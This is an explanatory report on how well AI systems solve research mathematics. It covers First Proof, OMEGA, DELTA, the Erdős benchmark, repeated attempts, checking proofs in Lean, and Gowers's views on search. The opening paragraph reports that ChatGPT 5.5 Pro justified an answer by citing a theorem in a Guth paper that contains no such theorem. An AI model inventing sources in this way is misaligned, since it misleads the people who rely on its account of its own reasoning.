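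The time a problem took its human author was a poor guide to how well the systems did on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on a statement about lattices built from trees, and two systems proved it essentially without error. Larry Guth spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on a bound for maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an older paper of Guth's, but that paper contains no such theorem.

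The systems also handled an unfamiliar definition. Sucharit Sarkar's problem asked whether a geometric object that he and his co-authors had only just defined can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly answered no and gave a counterexample, including Momus, which passed no other problem. Standard tools were enough once a reader understood the definition, though Sarkar's group had spent two or three hours trying to prove that it always can.

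None of the four systems found the main idea behind the problem set by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov. Take any non-negative weights that add up to 1 and include each of them independently with probability p. The question is for which values of p the included weights total at least p with probability at least p. The main idea was that, for small p, this bound follows from the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. A published partial result on the conjecture then proves the bound for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which covers 1/k for every whole number k and 2/k for k of at least 6. Its central tool was a special case of the conjecture, after a trivial rescaling, but its solution never mentions the conjecture.

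## Can a model go beyond the methods it was trained on?

An unsolved problem may still consist of steps that a model has practised many times in training. In several First Proof solutions, for example, the systems adapted a published argument to a new statement or applied standard tools to a new definition. Problems are harder for a model when they are larger than those it was trained on, require two methods together, or can't be solved by the familiar method. Researchers have studied these cases by controlling what a model is trained on. Small models usually extend a method to somewhat larger problems and sometimes combine methods, but they seldom abandon a familiar method when it fails. Experiments from 2026 suggest that more varied training helps with larger problems and new combinations, and on one simple test of combining problems, the performance gap nearly disappears in larger models.

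### New problems made of familiar steps

A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing out the French in between, even if it has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) uses this example to introduce a theorem about how errors add up along such a chain.

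Take a problem whose solution has T steps, each k tokens long. Before each step, the model reads what it has written so far and assigns probabilities to the next k tokens. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p (a natural logarithm), capped at a fixed maximum B. Let rᵢ be the average loss per token on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. Let R be the average loss on the last step, which contains the answer, when the model has to build on its own earlier steps, right or wrong. Then

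R ≤ (B·k / log 2) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

The proof uses the fact that the model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If that token is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss was at least log 2, and the average loss over the step's k tokens was at least (log 2)/k. Step i therefore contains an error in at most a fraction k·rᵢ/log 2 of cases. Adding these fractions bounds the chance of an error before the last step. Such an error adds at most B to the loss, and the final term in the sum covers the last step.

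No training example has to show the whole problem, as long as the training data contain each kind of step. The bound on the overall error is a constant times the sum of the errors at each step. The constant does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows with it. If each of 40 steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is at most 40%. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Halving the error rate per step would reduce that to about 18%.

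The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only if the summed loss is below (log 2)/k, which is about 0.014 for the whole chain when each step is 50 tokens. The theorem is more useful for understanding where errors come from.

Liang and colleagues also treat the case in which a step itself differs from the training data. Each rᵢ in the bound then becomes qᵢ + dᵢ, where qᵢ is the model's average loss on step i as it appears in the training data, and dᵢ is the largest difference, over all the predictors the model could have become, between the loss on the training version of the step and the loss on the version in the new problem. Every unfamiliar step therefore adds its own term, multiplied by the same constant. One such step can matter more than all the others. If 39 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the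 time, the chain succeeds about 48% of the time.

The model also has to learn the steps from a finite number of examples. With T steps and n examples of each, this adds a term that grows like √(T/n), since one model learns all the steps together. Going from 10 steps to 40 doubles this term, and using four times as many examples per step would cancel the increase.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. After training on three-step lists, it got 99% of new three-step lists and 79% of nine-step lists right. A version that had to give the final string without writing the intermediate ones got 76% of the three-step lists and 5% of the nine-step lists right. In another test, they showed the model one operation only on its own, never in a multi-step example. It still got between 67% and 87% of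 nine-step lists right, depending on the operation.

A model trained only on single operations did less well. It got 92% of three-step lists right but only 22% of nine-step lists. If a nine-step list were no harder than three three-step lists in a row, it would have got about 78% (0.92³) right. The steps in the nine-step lists were probably slightly unfamiliar, because a step with eight more operations waiting looks different from anything in single-step training.

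The theorem assumes that a correct sequence of steps exists, that the training data contain those kinds of steps, and that the text written so far contains everything needed for the next step. It does not cover reinforcement learning or searching among many attempts. It therefore fits the case where a mathematician has already split a proof into lemmas that resemble known ones, but it does not cover finding those lemmas, which is often the hard part of a research problem.

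### Practising one method and meeting another

For each setting in OMEGA, a benchmark of 40 problem templates, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. They then tested the model on new problems of the same type and on problems that differed from the training problems in one chosen way.

To test larger cases, Sun and colleagues trained a model on the two lowest levels of complexity and tested it on the third. The results varied widely by subject. On Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, accuracy rose by 61 points on the practised levels and 53 points on the harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. They suggest that the model had seen too little geometry in pretraining for rewards to build on, but they did not test this. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy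 on level 3 only from 6% to 10%, and training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%, where it had started.

Combining methods was harder. The model learned many of the separate skills well. Its accuracy on one type of polygon problem, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But on questions that needed two skills together, accuracy usually rose by only a few points, and it didn't improve on questions that combined common factors with polynomial roots. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a similar one, most of the gain disappeared, so the model seems to have learned something specific to those pairs.

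The hardest questions look like the practised ones but need a different method. In one practice question, the model must count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to split into cases by the number of c's. Three c's give 40 words, two give 60 and one gives 30, for a total of 130. In the test question, the model must count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

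After training, accuracy was near zero on most families of such questions, including the polynomial equations described earlier. It rose by 10 points on one family, but Sun and colleagues read the solutions and found that the model was still using the old method and had succeeded on variants simple enough for that method. For matrix rank, training raised accuracy on practised questions by 56 points but lowered it on patterned matrices like the earlier example, from 70% to about 40%. The untrained model could already solve most of the patterned questions, so training must have made it less likely to use something it knew.

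This is good evidence that narrow training can make a model rigid. It is weaker evidence about what models can do in general, because the design made failure likely. The model was rewarded a thousand times for using one method, then tested on a question where that method was useless. Commercial models train on a far wider range of problems.

### Learning something the model had always failed to do

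Some researchers, including Yue and colleagues (2025), had argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do given enough attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with OMEGA, tested this claim with DELTA, a set of programming problems.

One part of DELTA is based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen programs in that language. A typical task is to accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at tasks of this type, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

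Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model's attempts were all unsuccessful, which gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, so that a program that passed seven of ten test cases earned a reward of 0.7. Partial credit soon stopped helping by itself, but by then the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. At the paper's default settings, the flat period amounts to roughly 350,000 attempts, so even rare successes can eventually add up.

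The method does not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model never wrote a complete solution, even with partial credit. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on related tasks. Practice on matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success on the original problems, but practice on reading the tape as a binary number, a task of similar difficulty, did not help.

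In a second part of DELTA, the model had to write a program that computes where a ball is after bouncing inside a moving or rotating polygon. DELTA trained the model on basic problems, then tested it on the same three kinds of novelty as in OMEGA.

| New in its | OMEGA (mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B) | DELTA (bouncing-ball programs, Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| size or complexity | from 53 points gained (Zebra puzzles) to 4 (common factors) | 50–75% correct on easy variants, 15–50% on medium, under 10% on hard |
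| combination of methods | usually a few points gained, 15 at best | 60–70% correct on several pairs, from near zero |
| required method | near zero in most families | near zero |

Models were much better at combining methods in DELTA than in OMEGA. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the way programs fit together. A program that handles gravity and a moving box can have separate code for each, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new idea to join its two methods. This suggests that a proof that uses two lemmas one after the other is much easier for a model than one whose techniques have to interact.

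Models did not find an unfamiliar method in either experiment. In DELTA, the model kept failing on the problems that needed one, which had special starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly.

Partial credit is easy to give in programming because each test case is a separate check. Mathematical proofs have no obvious equivalent, though the DELTA paper suggests using step-by-step checkers and theorem provers. If such checks work, developers could train models on types of proof that the models now always fail. A long record of failure in one version of a model would then not be a reliable forecast for the next.

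### Skills first, then rewards

Two other small experiments help explain when a model learns to combine methods. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the separate skills and then practised the combined task by reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on new combinations, which the paper calls the "zero-shot" setting, compared with 10.5% for a version that had imitated solutions to the combined task from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) also found that reinforcement learning handled new combinations of known parts better than imitation did. The imitating models tended to fall back on the combinations they had seen most often. Neither experiment tested research mathematics, but both results agree with OMEGA's finding that a model needs a solid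 grasp of the parts and with DELTA's finding that it can then learn to join them.

The way a model must combine skills matters, as well as which skills it combines. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player must reach a target number using given numbers. To make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 7, a player can write (2 + 4) × (7 − 3), which has two independent halves, or 4 × (7 − (3 − 2)), in which each operation depends on the one inside it. Models trained by reinforcement learning went on to solve games with more numbers and with arrangements they had not practised. They learned balanced arrangements like the first expression sooner, and remained unreliable on ones nested to the right like the second.

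### Varied practice

If narrow practice makes a model rigid, varied practice ought to help. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this by changing the worked solutions that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. From one pool of correct solutions, they chose either a set that took very different routes to the answer or a set of the same size that took similar routes. The later training was the same in both cases.

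After training on puzzles, the model that had seen varied solutions solved more of the test problems than the other model, including problems harder than any it had practised on. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. Some puzzle types appeared in the later reinforcement learning but not in the worked solutions. On those, it led by 16.9 points when each model had eight attempts per problem.

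Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is about 8% when p is 1% and 57% when p is 10%. Average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest learns nothing from practice, while a model that solves every problem half the time has the same average accuracy but learns from almost every group. In a check on 64 mathematical problems, the model with varied solutions had mixed results on 35 problems and the other model on 30. That difference is small, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

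Varied solutions also gave better results than similar ones on held-out OMEGA problems. Another experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on puzzles and other reasoning tasks but no OMEGA problems. A version that had imitated solutions from five models beat one that had imitated a single model on OMEGA's combination problems, whatever the number of attempts.

Practice in one subject can also help in another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23% after the model imitated worked puzzle solutions, then to 29% after ordinary reinforcement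 learning. A drawback of this second stage was that tentative guesses became 70% rarer in the model's written reasoning and decisions to give up on an approach became 80% rarer, while long runs of calculation and checking became more common.

To counter this, they gave extra reward to correct solutions that an earlier copy of the model would have considered unlikely. The model went back to guessing and backtracking more often, and the share solved rose to 36%. The gain from 29% to 36% could be chance on such a small test, but the overall rise from 16% is less likely to be. On OMEGA's larger cases, this version solved 54.5% of the problems, compared with 48.5% for the model that had only imitated puzzle solutions. The mathematics must have come from earlier training, so the puzzles mainly taught the model to search better among methods it already had. The loss of backtracking may also explain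 why OMEGA's training on matrix rank lowered accuracy on the patterned matrices.

### Training a model to suggest a method

Another way to widen a model's search is to make it name a method before it starts solving. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B. One reads a problem and writes a short hint, called a reasoning abstraction, and the other tries to solve the problem using the hint. The hint-writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and a separate check rejects hints that give away the answer.

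In one problem from the 2025 AIME, such a hint left only a routine count to do. The problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The model's hint was to describe each divisor by its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, and there are 15 of them. The subset needs at least one divisor with a = 4 and at least one with b = 2. Of the 2¹⁵ subsets, 2¹² contain no divisor with a = 4, 2¹⁰ contain none with b = 2, and 2⁸ contain neither. This leaves 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 subsets, so the probability is 109/128.

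On the full AIME 2025, the untrained model scored 34%, and a version trained with standard reinforcement learning scored 38%. The pair of models averaged 42% over four hints per problem and scored 48% with the best of the four. Hints from the small model also raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger model, from 80% to 86%. For the same total number of attempts, using several different hints solved more problems than trying repeatedly without hints.

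These hints describe known techniques, useful lemmas and common mistakes for one problem at a time, not new mathematical concepts. The hint-writer first learned from examples that o4-mini had written. Still, the hints' success supports the earlier finding by Cui and colleagues that models often fail because they do not try a method they could use. A mathematician who suspects that a particular technique might work can supply the same kind of help by naming it in the prompt.

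### Do the failures carry over to larger models?

Most of these experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train models of that size repeatedly. The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from a simpler test of combination, in which two familiar school problems come one after the other and nothing else is new.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, made 1,200 such pairs from GSM8K, the school word problems mentioned earlier. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the answer, 6, becomes the size of a locker in the second. A model that solves 95% of the first problems and 95% of the second ones separately should solve about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of the pairs. Any shortfall from that 90% measures the difficulty of combining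 the two problems.

| Larger or costlier model | Shortfall, points | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |

Within each family, the larger or more expensive model lost less accuracy on chained problems. The cheaper models often scored nearly as well on the single problems, so an ordinary benchmark would have hidden the difference. Hosseini and colleagues found little sign that memorised test questions explained the shortfall. Instead, the weaker models were distracted by the extra text, or solved the first problem and then failed on the second. By 2024, the best model they tested could chain two easy problems with almost no loss, so the small models' failures don't show a limit of language models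 in general.

Even the strongest models of that period did badly on problems with long, complex chains of steps. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate word problems about who has how many apples, with full control over how the steps depend on one another. In the easier, linear problems, each step uses at most one earlier result. In the nonlinear ones, the solver has to work out several results separately and keep them until a later step combines them. Llama 3 70B was almost perfect on linear chains of up to ten steps. On the nonlinear problems, every model's accuracy, including GPT-4o's, fell towards zero as the problems grew. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but Opedal and colleagues still built a set of problems on which the two models solved only 5% and 11%, respectively.

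OMEGA found a similar pattern in leading models from early 2025. Sun and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini 100 problems at each level of complexity, and accuracy fell from near the maximum to near zero as complexity increased. Those failure rates are not a good basis for predicting the performance of newer systems that can write acceptable proofs for seven or nine of ten research problems, since these systems can clearly keep track of many dependent steps. Accuracy still falls as the number of steps grows, because a small chance of error at each step compounds, but the decline now starts to matter only in much longer solutions.

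OMEGA remained difficult for open models at the end of 2025. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 53% on it and 78% on AIME 2025. Qwen 3 32B scored 48% and 71%. A model can therefore be strong on competition problems and still miss about half of OMEGA's generated problems. These scores are weak evidence about the largest commercial models of late 2026, which have had far more training and may have learned OMEGA's special methods from their training data. A high score from such a model would show only that it can choose the right method from the many it knows, not whether it could invent one.

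In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how many methods leading models from the first half of 2026 have available. They sorted the solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 distinct strategies, using solutions that enthusiasts had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can split into cases by the colour of the unused cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260. A quicker way is to notice that every tower of eight extends in exactly one way to an arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1260.

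When asked for a single solution, the four models solved between 95% and 100% of the problems. Yang and colleagues then asked for as many different strategies as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 69% of the 217 human strategies, GPT-5.4 60%, DeepSeek-V3.2 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 46%. Together they found 81%. The models covered the largest share of human strategies in algebra and the smallest in geometry. Repeating the request on 20 of the problems gave diminishing returns, and after three rounds the best model had found 39 of 55 human strategies.

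The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the 217 strategies come from a community of solvers and a single mathematician would probably not list them all either. But it matters for anyone relying on a model to switch methods, because a model that solves nearly every problem in a set may be able to use only some of the methods that work, and you can't tell from its accuracy which ones are missing.

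The models also gave 50 valid strategies that were not among the human ones, 36 of them in combinatorics and probability. These are new only relative to the solutions that Yang and colleagues collected. The problems and many of their solutions are public, so some of these strategies may have been in the models' training data.

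## Can more attempts make up for unfamiliarity?

A model that nearly always fails on a problem may still solve it once in a hundred tries, and a computer can make a hundred tries in an afternoon. So besides training a model more broadly, developers can run it many times, or for much longer, and keep whatever works. How much this helps depends on the chance of success in a single try and on whether anyone can identify the correct answer.

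### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that one attempt succeeds is 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. If p is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts give only about a 1% chance. An even chance takes roughly 0.7/p attempts, which is 70 in the first case and 700,000 in the second. After ten failures the two problems look much the same, so p is hard to estimate. Even a capable model can have a p close to zero if all its attempts follow the same unsuitable strategy.

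In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues gave leading models of early 2025 up to 32 attempts at questions about distributing letters among containers of fixed sizes. Pass@k approached 100% on the simplest questions but stayed at zero at the sixth level of complexity. A model with even a 1% chance per attempt would have solved about 28% of those harder questions in 32 tries, so their true success rate was probably far below 1%. A program can solve one of the hardest examples by storing just 36 intermediate results, so length was not the obstacle.

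An average over many problems may not show which extreme applies. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) puts GPT-5.5 Pro's single-attempt success rate on minor open problems at 0.4%. That could mean that the model reliably solves four of every 1,000 such problems and never solves the rest, or that each attempt at any of them has a one-in-250 chance of success. With 500 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the model would solve four in the first case and about 865 in the second. Rybin thinks the first explanation is mostly right but wants more experiments.

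Adamczewski and Bloom have some of the best data on whether more attempts can make up for unfamiliarity. Besides the official run on 68 Erdős problems, they made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups. In the results table, a graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a colouring gives joined points different colours.

| Erdős problem | What the solution established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
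|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | graphs close enough to being two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | the sums of pairs from any large set of whole numbers have many different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | a set whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős expected | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | every graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
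| 571 | for each fraction α from 1 up to 2, there is a two-colourable graph G such that graphs on n points without G have at most about n^α lines | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | nothing | 0 of 172 | |

The model succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every problem had the same 7% chance of success, the chance of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been about one in seven million. So the success rates differ enormously between problems, much as Rybin guessed, and repeated attempts helped on a few problems with intermediate rates. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and they added three solutions to the official two.

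A later model may also solve a problem that an earlier one failed repeatedly. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had been solved, according to its web page, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models improved on FrontierMath too, a benchmark of very hard questions with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that models had solved 57% of the questions at least once, and judged about 20% to be out of reach of the models of the time. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on a revised version of the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems*.

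### Thinking for longer

Independent attempts can't use what earlier ones found, but a model that reasons for longer can build on its failures. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) then measured how often its models solved the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute. Even with the largest budget, the model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. At that rate, two independent attempts have about a 75% chance of at least one success, and five have about a 97% chance.

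Doubling the number of independent attempts can at most double the success rate. Rybin compared OpenAI's curve with what repeated attempts would give and found that longer reasoning was a better use of the same compute. He also estimated that the whole chain of thought was at most two million tokens long, assuming that OpenAI's published summary is about a twentieth of the length of the original. At the highest price he knew of for running a single model, that many tokens would cost less than $100.

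The success rate of one half does not predict success on other open problems, because OpenAI measured it on a problem that its model had already solved. A hint may also help more than a lot of extra computing. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the same conjecture by giving it a small hint.

Longer reasoning can even lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on OMEGA's simplest questions and found that in about 38% of the wrong responses, the model had reached the right answer and then changed it. A reliable check would have let the model stop at the right answer.

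### Picking out the correct attempt

A high pass@k means that at least one of the attempts is probably correct, not that the correct one can be identified. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts with a success rate of one in 10,000, and a checker accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. The checker will pass about one correct proof and 100 wrong ones. At a success rate of 10%, it would pass about 1,000 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones. The rarer correct attempts are, the stricter the check has to be. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) likewise concludes that when a model's attempts include a correct path, stronger verification could improve results.

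People are too slow to check the results of a large search, and models are too unreliable. First Proof's organisers needed thirty specialists to referee 39 solutions in June 2026, and no panel could read 10,000. Automatic graders are faster, but those in the olympiad system described earlier accepted both of the system's failed proofs.

A proof checker removes almost all of the false acceptances. In the Erdős benchmark, the Comparator program compiles the model's Lean file in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the statement that Adamczewski and Bloom set. It rejects proofs that use extra axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core. A system can then produce thousands of wrong proofs without taking up any referee's time. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million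 Millennium Prize Problems* describes as the crucial part of verification left to humans.

Formal proof is expensive, however. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of budget before it produces a proof that Lean accepts. Some problems don't need a formal proof because a program can check the answer directly, such as a factor of a large number, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement.

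Checkers also let a system search one step at a time. Suppose a proof consists of eight lemmas and the model proves each one in a tenth of its attempts. It would then prove all eight in a single attempt only once in 10⁸ tries. If Lean can check each lemma separately, the model needs about ten attempts per lemma, or 80 in all. This works only if somebody has already listed the right lemmas, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it leads to the theorem.

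### Search trees and pruning

Without a list of lemmas, the search branches at every step. If a proof takes eight steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10⁸ possible paths, and perhaps only one reaches the theorem. A mathematician who can see that eight of the ten options at each step are hopeless has only 2⁸ = 256 paths left. Discarding options this way is called pruning.

Pruning can matter more than speed, and its benefit grows with the length of the proof. A machine that works 10,000 times as fast as the mathematician but discards nothing will cover its 10⁸ paths in the time she would take to try 10,000. She has only 256 to try, so she finishes first. If the proof had only four steps, the machine would win easily, because it would cover all 10,000 paths in the time she took to try one.

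The judgement need not be very good. If the mathematician discards the right option one time in five, they have a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of keeping the right path through all eight steps. A search without pruning would have to try about 17 million paths to have the same chance of success.

Real problems can also be solved in more than one way. Adamczewski and Bloom think that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. This may help explain why the model never failed on either problem.

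### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem combined a huge amount of search with a lot of pruning. The problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds, and it can under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that could run code and exchange messages. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens, at least 65,000 times Rybin's estimate for the unit distance problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars.

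The pass@k formula does not describe this search, because the agents did not work independently. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the company moved agents off the other Millennium Prize problems and gave them that solution to work from. It later collected the most useful ideas from each group and shared them among the groups.

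According to Quanta Magazine, the agents also relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who produce a breakdown by combining an infinite cascade of simpler solutions. The two mathematicians had not managed to keep the outside force smooth when they combined the solutions. Because their strategy had already narrowed the search considerably, the work of the 10,000 agents is poor evidence of what the same computing power could do on a problem without such a strategy.

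### What kind of search suits a machine?

A few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked why nearly all the most famous AI results had been examples or counterexamples rather than general theorems. His answer starts from two strengths of language models, their extensive knowledge of mathematics and their speed, which lets them make many failed attempts. These strengths suit problems that can be solved by trying fairly standard ideas until one works. He thinks experts' reactions support this, because they were often amazed at first, then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

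Finding an example is often a problem of this sort, but not always. Gowers lists eight ways of looking for one.

| Way of finding an example | What the searcher does | Does it suit a machine, according to Gowers? |
|---|---|---|
| off the shelf | tries the standard examples one after another | yes |
| standard constructions | combines basic examples, for instance through products or limits | he does not say |
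| metavariables | starts the proof with the object unspecified and works out what it must satisfy | less well |
| proving the opposite | tries to prove that no example exists and learns from where the attempt breaks down | less well |
| successive approximation | makes a guess, diagnoses what is wrong with it and guesses again | less well |
| just do it | builds the object piece by piece, meeting one requirement at each stage | yes |
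| random choice | shows that a randomly chosen object has a good chance of working | yes, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| generic choice | shows that the objects that fail form a negligible set | yes |

The "just do it" method can, for example, build an infinite string of 0s and 1s that is missing from a given list of such strings. It makes the new string's first digit differ from the first digit of the first string, its second digit from the second digit of the second string, and so on. Each requirement is easy to meet, and the training data contain many arguments of this kind.

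The solution of x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 described earlier substitutes x = t + a/t, where a is a metavariable whose value is not yet known. The algebra then forces a to be −2. In a research problem, working out the unknown may take many rounds, and after each one the searcher has to judge whether the remaining requirements are getting easier to meet.

Gowers calls this kind of judgement a "nose". He thinks it lets mathematicians prune a search tree severely and that models don't yet have it to the same extent. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, many of the approaches it suggested looked promising until he thought them through. It often ended by reducing the question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging until this had happened five times without obvious progress.

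He gives two reasons why a sense of which directions are promising may not simply emerge as models grow. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model trained on them gets few examples of which directions were fruitful and which were not. Second, a system that can run a vast search has little need to prune it. On this account, mathematicians keep an advantage only where the search tree is both deep and highly branched.

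The first reason is weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, which produce plenty of dead ends of their own. Gowers acknowledges that mathematicians also learn research largely by doing it, and reinforcement learning is a form of learning by doing. But a reward for the final result doesn't show which step was the mistake. He suggests also penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. Rybin reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind both think models can learn research taste.

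Mathematicians can also misjudge which approaches are worth pursuing. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman briefly considered disproving the unit distance conjecture with an approach similar to the one that eventually worked, but gave it up because such attempts take a long time and often fail. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he says AI systems can keep going for longer than mathematicians without being overwhelmed.

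### Theorems since August 2026

Gowers expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and some have. He had written that the strongest general theorems from language models were mostly not at the level of the models' strongest counterexamples.

Testing this requires deciding what counts as an example, and logical form is a poor guide. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Written formally, his theorem begins "there is a number N", but Gowers would not call it an example, because finding N was not the difficult part. By the same standard, only two of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions are examples, namely the dense sets of problem 1 and the graphs of problem 571. Problem 74 is officially a disproof, since Erdős and his co-authors suspected that certain graphs existed. But the model showed that none exist if the condition on them is strict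 enough, and the work was in proving something about every graph of that kind. That makes the solution a general theorem, as are those to problems 126 and 548.

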